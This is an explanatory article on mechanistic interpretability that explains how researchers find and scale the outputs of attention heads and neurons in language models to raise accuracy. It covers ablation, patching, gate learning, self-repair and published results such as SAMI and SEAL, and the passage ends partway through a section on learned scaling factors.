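# Amplifying Internal Components of Language Models to Improve Accuracy

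## What it means to amplify part of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, can often find a few of the network's many small parts that influence a particular kind of answer. A researcher amplifies some of these parts by multiplying their output by a number greater than 1, without changing the rest of the network, and then checks whether the model answers more questions correctly.

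The parts are called components, and the number is called the amplification factor, written *s*. When *s* = 1, the model is unchanged. When *s* = 0, the component contributes nothing. This is one form of ablation, the standard way to find out what a component does.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of them that most work on amplification uses. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds another vector to it. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

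Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position *i*, a head assigns a weight to every token up to and including *i*. The weights sum to 1. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output is

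$$a_h = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token *j*, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that determine what the head takes from a token and how it writes the result. A different pair of matrices produces the attention weights, so a researcher can change where a head attends without changing what it writes, or the reverse.

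The rest comes from the feed-forward (MLP) layer, which processes each token position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the stream at the final position with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit, for example, doesn't change the probabilities. A token that leads another by 0.5 logits is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text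 and repeats the process.

### Where the factor enters

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the work of layer *l* as a sum:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

The residual stream after the layer, $r_l$, is the stream before it plus the output $a_{l,h}$ of each head plus the output $m_l$ of the MLP. To amplify a chosen set of heads *M*, they multiply only those terms:

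$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h \notin M} a_{l,h} + s\sum_{h \in M} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Su and colleagues point out that multiplying the chosen heads' output weights by *s* has the same effect, so nobody needs to intervene while the model runs. The same method works for neurons, since $m_l$ is itself a sum with one term per neuron.

The step from stream to logits is linear (normalisation aside, on which more below), so each logit is also a sum with one contribution from every component. Take a component's contribution to the right token and subtract its contribution to the wrong one. The result, *d*, is how far that component directly pushes the right answer ahead. If *g* is the right token's lead in the unmodified model, negative when it trails, then the lead after scaling is

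$$g(s) = g + (s-1)\,d$$

### One head, two questions

Suppose a prompt reads: "Ana's box holds 12 pens. Ben's box holds 9 pens. How many pens does Ana's box hold?" The right token is "12" and the model prefers "9" by 0.5 logits. Suppose also that one head finds the first number after the name in the question and copies it, adding 1.1 to the logit of "12" and 0.4 to that of "9". (All these numbers are invented.) The head already pushes the right way, by 0.7, but other components outweigh it. Considering only this direct effect, the answer flips once $0.7(s-1)$ exceeds 0.5, which means

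$$s > 1 + \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 1.71$$

At *s* = 2, "12" leads by 0.2.

Suppose the question is instead "Ana's box holds 12 pens. She gives 3 away. How many pens does Ana's box hold now?" The model correctly answers "9", which leads "12" by 0.2. The same head still copies the 12, adding, say, 0.5 more to "12" than to "9", which favors the wrong answer. Amplifying the head by a factor of *s* changes the right token's lead to $0.2 - 0.5(s-1)$, which is negative when *s* exceeds 1.4.

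| Factor *s* | Lead of the right token, lookup question | Lead of the right token, subtraction question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

No value of *s* gets both questions right, and at 1.5 the model gets both wrong. A change in benchmark accuracy is therefore the share of answers that scaling corrected minus the share it made wrong. The formula also implies that moderate scaling mostly affects answers where the leading tokens have similar logits. If the wrong token led by 5 logits instead of 0.5, the same head would need a factor above 8 to correct the answer. Factors used in practice tend to be much smaller (Su and colleagues settled on 1.2 and 1.4 for mathematical reasoning), and very large ones can make a model just repeat itself.

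Real models contain attention heads that make the right answer less likely across a whole task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) studied GPT-2-small, which has 144 heads, on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right continuation is "Rebecca". Some heads copy the right name and raise its logit, while others, called Negative Name Mover heads, lower it.

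Even if one amplifies the helpful heads, it may be a mistake to suppress the harmful ones. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the model further on this task, the harmful heads grew stronger too, and they were still growing stronger after long training. The researchers take this as a hint that these heads matter to the task in some way that their direct effect doesn't measure.

This calculation can miss several effects. Every later layer reads the altered stream and may respond to it. In some settings, later components partly cancel the change, which researchers call self-repair. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) presents a case in a four-layer transformer where later components erase what earlier ones wrote, making an earlier component's apparent contribution to the logits misleading. Normalisation can also matter. Many recent models divide the stream by a single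 positive number. At the end of the network, this changes the size of the lead but not its sign, but before an intermediate layer, it means that a larger output from one head shrinks everything else the layer reads. The 1.71 is therefore a prediction that can be tested by running the modified model.

### The ability may be present but underused

Multiplying a component's output by 2 adds no new knowledge to the network, so if amplification raises accuracy, the useful signal must already have been there but too weak to determine the answer. The hypothesis behind the field is that a model has the ability to answer some of the questions it gets wrong, but uses that ability too weakly.

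*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea, and one of its examples closely resembles the two-token race above. Gemma-2-9b-Instruct, an open model from Google, is working through a problem about absent pupils and has written "6 girls were absent, but". Its solution ends in the correct answer if the next token is "the", but goes wrong if it is "no". The model can evidently produce both solutions, and a small difference in logits decides between them. The paper also draws on work such as *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) for the idea that several mechanisms inside a model compete, some sound for the task and others adding noise.

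Occasional right answers are decent evidence that a model has an ability, but they are not proof. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that some sampled solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

The main motivation for amplification comes from studies of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has, perhaps one can strengthen them by hand. Proponents usually cite three papers for this idea, but some support it better than others.

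In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small models whose abilities they controlled, such as a network built to count one letter and then fine-tuned to count another. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a thin "wrapper" on top, and removing a few weights or neurons could bring the old behaviour back. This is good evidence that abilities persist through fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning strengthens them, which they list as only one of three possible explanations.

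The result people most often have in mind comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024). *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* tested whether models could say which object is in which of seven boxes. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions of it fine-tuned for arithmetic were right 82% of the time. A circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) of 72 heads matched the base model's 66% when the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with an average. The same 72 heads from the arithmetic models scored 72% and 73%, better than the whole original model, while random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. The researchers then took the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name in the tuned models and inserted them into Llama-7B, which recovered the full gain in accuracy.

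The old circuit did get better, but it did not account for the whole improvement, because the circuits in the arithmetic models had grown to 175 heads. The inserted outputs also carried better information about the right object, rather than the old information at greater strength.

Chhabra and colleagues come closest to literal amplification. Fine-tuning on the Mark-and-Rebecca task raised the correct name's average lead from about 3.6 logits to 6.3 after one pass through the data and 26.8 after a hundred. One head's direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. But that head also changed from a backup, which copies names when the main heads fail, to a regular copier, and other heads improved partly by attending less to the wrong name.

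Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object to the choice of tasks. GPT-2 already gets around 98% on the name task, so the widening lead could correct few wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on problems the models initially did badly on, such as arithmetic and number sequences. The components in the circuit stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate. This is a problem for amplification, because multiplying a head's output by a single factor strengthens all of its outgoing connections equally and cannot rewire any of them.

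The hypothesis therefore looks most plausible for tasks a model already does fairly well but unreliably, and least plausible for tasks it mostly fails. Even in the favourable cases, fine-tuning changed what heads attended to and what they output, as well as the strength of that output. Only experiments can show how much of fine-tuning's benefit a single multiplier can capture.

### Four ways to intervene

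Papers use the word "amplify" for several different operations. In terms of the head output $a_h$ above, they come apart as follows.

Scaling a head's output replaces $a_h$ with $s\,a_h$. The head attends to the same tokens, and its output points in the same direction but is larger. Scaling therefore has almost no effect on prompts where the output would have been close to zero.

Scaling attention weights changes the $\alpha_{ij}$ instead, for instance to make a head attend more to the question and less to the filler around it. Because the weights normally sum to 1, more attention to one token means less to the others, and the content of the output changes along with its size. (Multiplying all the weights by *s* and skipping the renormalisation would just be output scaling again.)

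Adding a direction replaces $a_h$ with $a_h + c\,v$, where *v* is a steering direction, a fixed vector the researcher computes beforehand, and *c* sets its strength. This adds the same vector on every prompt, regardless of what the head computes. In the pens example, a direction that makes "12" more likely would do so even on prompts with no pens in them.

Updating weights means training the chosen components by adjusting their matrices in small steps to reduce an error. It is the most flexible of the four methods, since it can change where a head attends and what it writes. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash and colleagues use doubling only to select components whose doubled output favours the right token. They then discard the doubling and train the selected components. Output scaling also changes weights if the factor is built into them, but it adjusts only one number rather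 than thousands or millions.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of questions come up throughout the literature:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, some 1,000 of them for testing, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns GSM8K problems into 100 templates with 50 variants each.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger and considerably harder MATH dataset.
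- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics, and amplification papers mostly use it to check for damage to other abilities.

Scores on the mathematical sets depend heavily on whether the model writes out its working (its chain of thought) or answers immediately. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Gains with direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts are therefore measured from very different baselines, even when the questions are the same.

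## Finding the components to amplify

Pythia-410M, a small open language model, has 384 attention heads and nearly 100,000 neurons. To find the few worth amplifying, a researcher chooses a behaviour and a way to score it, builds pairs of inputs that differ in that behaviour, and picks the token position at which to intervene. The researcher then ranks the components and checks the ranking by changing the top ones and rerunning the model. Most ranking methods are meant to explain a model's answers rather than improve them, so a high rank is weaker evidence than it may seem that amplifying a component will improve accuracy.

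### Score, inputs and position

The usual score for a component is the logit difference, the right token's logit minus the wrong token's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability and accuracy, mainly because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model contributes. Accuracy is even worse for ranking components, because ten that each help a little may all look useless if none flips an answer alone. But the logit difference can also improve when a change merely damages the model. Such damage flattens all the logits, so if the wrong token was ahead, its lead shrinks. It's worth checking the two logits separately to catch this.

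The search uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect. It can only find components that respond to that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find the components that handle the landmark. Pairing the first prompt with an Italian version of it would instead find the components that respond to the language. Neither pair would reveal components that respond to the answer being a place, since the answer is a place in every prompt. Similarly, in the pens example, asking about Ana's box in one prompt and Ben's in the other would find heads that select which number to copy, but not heads that detect numbers.

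Token position matters because a head produces an output at every token but may affect the answer at only one. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives GPT-2-small a sentence that first mentions John and Mary together and then breaks off at "John gave the bag to", along with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, the information about who is giving is at the second "John". In layers 7 and 8, it moves to the final token. A search of only the final token would miss whatever the earlier layers do.

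### Removing a component

Some methods select components without changing the model. Su and colleagues pick heads whose output points in nearly the same direction as a concept's vector. Others train a classifier to decode the right answer from each head. These methods take little compute, but they don't show that the model uses the selected heads to produce its answer.

Ablation tests a component by replacing its output, running the model and recording how far the score falls. This takes one run per component and prompt. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes the objection that zeros and averages can put the network in a state that no real text produces. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024)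 reports that in Pythia-160M, replacing one late head's output with zero sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the final normalisation could have caused this, because nothing else came after that head.

Ablation can also pick out heads that aren't specific to the task. A head may matter because it tracks grammar or language, and removing it will lower the score on almost any task.

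### Patching in both directions

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved version. This again takes one run per component, plus one run to save the activations.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean output is necessary to maintain it. The two directions can select different heads, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output. Suppose first that C works only if A and B both do, and then that either one is enough:

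| Patched alone | AND: clean into corrupted | AND: corrupted into clean | OR: clean into corrupted | OR: corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | breaks the answer | restores the answer | no effect |
| B | no effect | breaks the answer | restores the answer | no effect |
| C | restores the answer | breaks the answer | restores the answer | breaks the answer |

Restoring only A does nothing in the AND circuit because B is still corrupted, while corrupting only A does nothing in the OR circuit because B still works. Real models contain both arrangements. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and heads that duplicate each other behave like an OR. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss one of these two kinds of heads.

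Patching can also attribute an earlier component's contribution to a later one. Patching in a neuron's clean output may restore the answer because that output depends on clean input from a head two layers below, so the patch includes the head's contribution.

### Estimating patches with gradients

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all of these results at once by treating the score *m* as a straight-line function of each activation:

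$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the component's output in the run under study, *a′* is the replacement, and the gradient is the rate at which the score changes with *a*. One backward pass computes every gradient, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Nanda estimates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL at about 30,000 times.

The approximation works fairly well for small pieces, such as a single head's output, but poorly for the whole residual stream. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested it on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and studied two ways it misses important components. The first is saturation. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes barely move it, so the gradient is near zero even if a full patch would change where the head attends. The second is cancellation, where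 a component's direct effect on the answer nearly offsets its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can bring the estimate to near zero.

The improved version of the estimate recalculates the attention weights instead of using the gradient to approximate how they change. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient blocked, which disrupts the cancellation. False positives matter less than false negatives, because a researcher can run the actual patch on the top-ranked components and discard those that have no effect, but won't test the components that the estimate missed.

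### Learning a gate for every head

These methods usually test one component at a time. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies every head's output by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trains all the gates together to make the correct text more likely. The model's weights stay frozen. The method needs no paired prompts, works on free-form solutions, and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

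A gate near 1 can mean either that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from a shared starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high despite the pressure towards 0, interfering if its gate stays low despite the pressure towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure each time. They then switched heads off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed its probability.

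The labels depend heavily on the random seed. Nam and colleagues ran the fit on four Llama 3 models, with ten seeds each. On mathematics, 74% to 81% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 18% to 38% in all ten. On syntax, more than half the heads were interfering in at least one run, but at most 0.2% in all ten. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each of which is enough for the task. A single fit finds one of these sets, and another seed would give a different one.

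The cap at 1 also limits what the method can show about amplification. A gate that settles at 1 shows that weakening the head hurts performance on the task, but not what effect multiplying its output by 1.3 would have.

### Scoring what a head writes

For long documents, the usual targets are retrieval heads, which fetch relevant text from earlier in the input. The standard way to find them is to hide a short fact (the needle) in a long text and credit a head each time the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the token the model generates. This works if the model copies its answer word for word.

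Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that token matching fails when the answer follows from the meaning of the passage. In their example, the right answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives these words an attention weight of 0.30, but its output adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Head B gives them a weight of only 0.08, but its output adds 1.3 to that logit. A detector based on attention picks head A, and one based on token matching would reject both heads because "Eiffel Tower" does not match "Yuki".

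Their score, LOCOS, measures what the head writes. In the notation of the previous section, the contribution of source token *j* to the logit of the right answer *y* is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y$$

where $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute that token's logit. LOCOS adds up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. The subtraction removes heads that would favour the answer wherever they looked. Each test prompt needs only one forward pass.

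Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000, compared with 0.292 when they disabled 50 heads chosen by the standard detector. Performance on simple arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed near normal.

To check whether performance fell simply because the removed heads had been selected for raising the answer's logit, the researchers also removed heads that contributed strongly to the answer from text outside the needle. Performance hardly changed.

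Part of LOCOS's advantage comes from comparing the needle with its surroundings, since a control that kept the subtraction but used only attention weights reached 0.148 on Qwen3-8B. Across six models, LOCOS did clearly better than the attention-only score on three and about equally well on two. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score found the more damaging heads. Scoring the output seems to make the search more reliable, though not better on every model.

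LOCOS's formula has no term for the wrong answer, so a head that raises the right and wrong answers equally can score well. Its top ten heads and the top ten found by activation patching had only two in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. The researchers advise treating the selected heads as important collectively, so the ranking is a poor basis for amplifying only the top one or two.

### Self-repair

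Ablation rankings are also less reliable because networks partly compensate for removed components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual sentences. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

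Rushing and Nanda found the same behaviour for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The amount varies widely from token to token, and sometimes the repair exceeds the head's lost contribution.

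Self-repair can change the order in which ablation ranks heads. Suppose head X adds 1.0 to the right answer and later components restore 70% of that when X is ablated, while head Y adds 0.5 and nothing compensates for its loss. Ablation then gives X a score of 0.3 and Y a score of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda think that the most important heads usually stand out anyway, because importance is so unequally distributed, and that borderline heads are more likely to be misranked.

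For amplification, the mechanism behind the repair matters as much as its size. Take head X again:

- If a later neuron cancels 70% of whatever X writes, the net effect of X is 0.3. Doubling X gives 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, a gain of 0.3.
- If a backup head is silent while X works and adds 0.7 when X is missing, doubling X gives the full gain of 1.0.

X has an ablation score of 0.3 in both cases, but doubling it helps more than three times as much in the second. Both mechanisms exist. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is ablated. On sentences like the Mark-and-Rebecca example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two negative heads, which make the right name less likely. The final normalisation also contributes, perhaps 30% of the repair by Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, but it can't change which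 token scores highest.

### Confirming a set of heads

Since components interact, the final check should change the selected heads together and compare the result with that of changing random heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) do this carefully in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C, varied the number of each, and measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no", neither of which was correct. They wanted to find heads that respond to the balance of evidence, without the associations that real sentences carry.

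They set the outputs of whole sets of heads to zero and measured how much of the shift disappeared. They also patched in average outputs from the opposite count and measured how well the shift reappeared. Zeroing sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66% to 92% of the shift. These interventions acted at the final token. The same interventions at the positions of the letters removed less than 6%.

The harder test used English. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and said whether one state had more support than the other. It was right 77% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen using English prompts lowered it by 15.2 points.

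So the heads also matter outside the artificial prompts, and the matched random sets rule out the possibility that any eight heads at those depths would do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected heads might help the model weigh the reports or might just help it write "yes" or "no". Amplifying them could improve the answers if they weigh evidence, but amplifying a head that just writes "yes" would mostly make the model answer "yes" more often.

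### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without its normal output. Patching tests whether that output is sufficient, meaning that inserting it into a corrupted run restores the behaviour. Amplifying the component is justified only if more of its output would improve the answers, and neither test establishes that.

Let *g*(*s*) be the right token's lead when the component's output is multiplied by *s* and the rest of the network is allowed to change in response. Zero ablation measures *g*(1) − *g*(0), while amplification depends on *g*(*s*) − *g*(1) for *s* above 1. The first difference would predict the second if *g* were linear, but *g* can level off before *s* reaches 1. Suppose a head writes a signal of strength 1.0, and a later neuron adds 2 logits to the right answer whenever the signal exceeds 0.6. Removing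 the head lowers the lead by 2 logits and patching it back restores them, so the head is both necessary and sufficient. Doubling the head's output has no effect, because the neuron still adds the same 2 logits.

Amplifying a component can also improve accuracy when removing it would have no effect. In the first pens question, the model was already wrong, so removing the copying head would leave accuracy unchanged, but doubling the head corrects the answer.

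The gradient is more informative here. In the attribution-patching formula, replacing *a* with *s a* gives an estimated gain of

$$g(s) - g(1) \approx (s-1)\; a\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}$$

This is the slope of the curve at *s* = 1. It is exact for a very small amplification and requires no corrupted prompt, but it can be inaccurate at *s* = 2, where the curve may have flattened or turned down.

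The choice of questions also affects which components a search finds. Localisation studies tend to use prompts the model already answers correctly, and LOCOS discards trials in which the model's answer overlaps too little with the reference. The heads found this way contribute to correct answers, but amplification has to fix wrong answers without spoiling correct ones. A direct search would therefore scale each candidate by a factor above 1, test it on questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, and keep the candidates whose amplification corrects more answers than it spoils. Prakash and colleagues' doubling test is closer to this than any ablation score.

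## Scaling the output of attention heads

The simplest form of amplification multiplies the outputs of a few selected heads by one number. Su and colleagues tried this on mathematical reasoning, using Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD) to select the heads and Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI) to scale them. Other methods learn a separate factor for every head and have produced much larger gains, partly by weakening some heads.

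### Five heads and one factor

SAMD represents a concept as a vector, usually the average of the residual stream over prompts that express the concept minus the average over prompts that lack it. Both averages normally use the last token in the final layer. For reasoning, Su and colleagues used only the first average, taken over the first 100 questions of the GSM8K test set, without the answers.

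SAMD then measures how closely each head's output points in the direction of this vector, *v*. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. Each head's score is its average over the set of prompts *D*:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_h(p),\, v\big)$$

This takes one forward pass per prompt. Su and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 448 in Gemma-7B. The best scores in Llama are only about 0.2, but two random vectors of the same size (4,096 numbers) would typically score within 0.02 of zero.

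The score has two weaknesses as a guide to what to amplify. First, cosine ignores the size of a head's output, so a head that writes a vector of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.3 outranks one that writes a vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.15. The second head adds 25 times as much in the direction of *v*, so scaling it would have far more effect. Second, without the subtraction, *v* contains everything the 100 prompts have in common, including their format. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the five heads may include unnecessary ones or leave out necessary ones.

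SAMI multiplies the five outputs by *s*. The table shows the GSM8K scores, then the changes in score on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (Python programming).

| Model | *s* | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | CommonsenseQA | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 84.61 | 85.44 | −0.08 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.2 | 54.36 | 56.71 | +0.41 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

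The paper's headline gain of 1.6 points is the mean of 0.83 for Llama and 2.35 for Gemma. On the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, that is 11 more right answers for Llama and 31 more for Gemma. Llama's gain is within the score's sampling error. Its score fell more on MBPP+ than it rose on GSM8K, and it fell by 0.07 on MT-bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10. According to a third-party summary of the 2026 conference version, Su and colleagues also report a score of 40.58 on the harder MATH problems, up from 39.78.

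The researchers used test questions, without their answers, to choose the heads. This is a fairly mild problem, because the questions alone can't show which heads lead to correct solutions. Su and colleagues compare this use of test data to test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to unlabelled test inputs.

The choice of *s* could matter more. Comparing factors by accuracy requires questions with known answers. Su and colleagues report finding 1.4 and 1.2 "via a grid search" but don't say which questions they used. If they used the test set, each reported score is the best of several attempts, and some of the gain is luck. A replication can avoid this problem by using GSM8K's training problems to choose both the heads and the factor.

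Negative factors had much larger effects. Su and colleagues found five heads associated with French in Gemma-2-2b-it and reversed their outputs by setting *s* to −1. On 3,188 questions written in French, the share of French responses fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. So cosine similarity can find heads that control a feature of the output. Raising accuracy is harder, because amplifying a head that influences a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve that reasoning.

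### Removing heads one at a time

In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) worked on line retrieval, a task with more room for improvement. The model reads a long list of named lines, each with a number of up to five digits, and has to give the number on one of them. LongChat-7B, an open model built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, was right 98% of the time at 9,000 tokens but only 32% at 31,000. The model can clearly look up a number, so its failure on longer inputs looks like the kind that amplification might fix.

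The researchers removed each of the model's 1,024 heads, one at a time, and measured accuracy at a medium and a long input length. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by 20 points or more, and removing others raised it by about as much. They then formed one group of heads whose removal raised accuracy at both lengths and another of heads whose removal lowered it at both.

Multiplying the outputs of the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%, and also multiplying the outputs of the helpful heads by 1.1 raised it further. Multiplying the outputs of the helpful heads by 0.9 lowered accuracy sharply. A 10% change was enough to produce these effects because it applied to many heads at once.

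These scores probably overstate the method's benefit. Every line-retrieval score in the paper is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per length, so the rise from 32% to 56% would be 12 more correct answers. Lee and colleagues describe no separate test questions for this experiment. When researchers try 1,024 heads on 50 questions, some heads will look harmful by chance, and weakening them will seem to help on those same questions. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole 24-point gain, but testing on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

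A head can also mix helpful and harmful signals. It first produces a list of 128 numbers, called channels, which the output matrix then converts to the width of the stream. Lee and colleagues took the head whose removal helped most and zeroed its channels one by one. Zeroing channel 94 alone raised accuracy by 12 points, while zeroing some of the others lowered it. Scaling down the whole head by a single factor weakens all 128 channels together, including the helpful ones.

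### Learning the factors

Testing every head by removing it takes a lot of compute when inputs are long. If each test used 50 prompts of 31,000 tokens, testing all 1,024 heads would take about 1.6 billion tokens. Gradient descent can instead adjust all the scaling factors at once, an approach that predates both SAMI and SEAL.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained factors on small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", where the model has to choose between Berlin and Paris. Each factor scales the output of a whole attention or MLP layer, or the stream itself, at one token position. In the notation used here, the factor is

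$$s = 1 + \beta\alpha$$

Training sets α separately for each place in the network, while β is a single dial for all of them. At β = 0 the model is unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues wanted β = 1 to make the model prefer Berlin and β = −1 to make it prefer Paris, so they were studying control in both directions rather than accuracy. They chose the values of α that maximise

$$E + \lambda_F F + \lambda_M M$$

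The first term, *E*, measures effectiveness. It is zero when each setting of the dial puts the intended token ahead by a chosen margin, and becomes more negative as the token falls further short of that margin. *F*, for faithfulness, penalizes changes to the model's next-token probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *M*, for minimality, is minus the sum of the absolute values of α, which pushes most factors back to 1. The two λ weights set how much effectiveness the researchers will give up to keep the rest of the model unchanged.

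They compared the factors with steering vectors trained at the same places. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, scaling the stream after each layer takes 912 factors, while adding a vector at each of those places takes about 1.46 million numbers. The two methods traded off effectiveness against faithfulness about equally well, and scaling usually changed fewer places. But with one set of training settings on GPT-2-small, the factors were less effective than the vectors. On an effectiveness scale where 0 is perfect, the factors scored −0.99 on the training prompts, −1.57 on new prompts of the same form and −2.66 on prompts with different wording, compared with −0.06, −0.12 and −2.16 for the vectors.

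The fixed factors are also tied to token positions, so they can't be reused on a prompt of another length. Stoehr and colleagues addressed this by computing each factor from the activation *h* it scales:

$$\alpha = g \cdot \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here *g* is a trained vector that the model uses at every position in a layer. The factor is large wherever *h* points in the direction of *g*. This version scored −0.30 on new prompts of the same form and −2.10 on the reworded ones.

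Lee and colleagues avoid the problem more simply by giving each head one factor that applies at every position. They trained these factors on 50 synthetic examples with the same format as the test but random content. Training took about 40 minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-parameter model. A second version has one factor per channel, which raises the number of factors from 1,024 to about 131,000. In the common-words task in this table, the model must find the words that occur most often in a long list.

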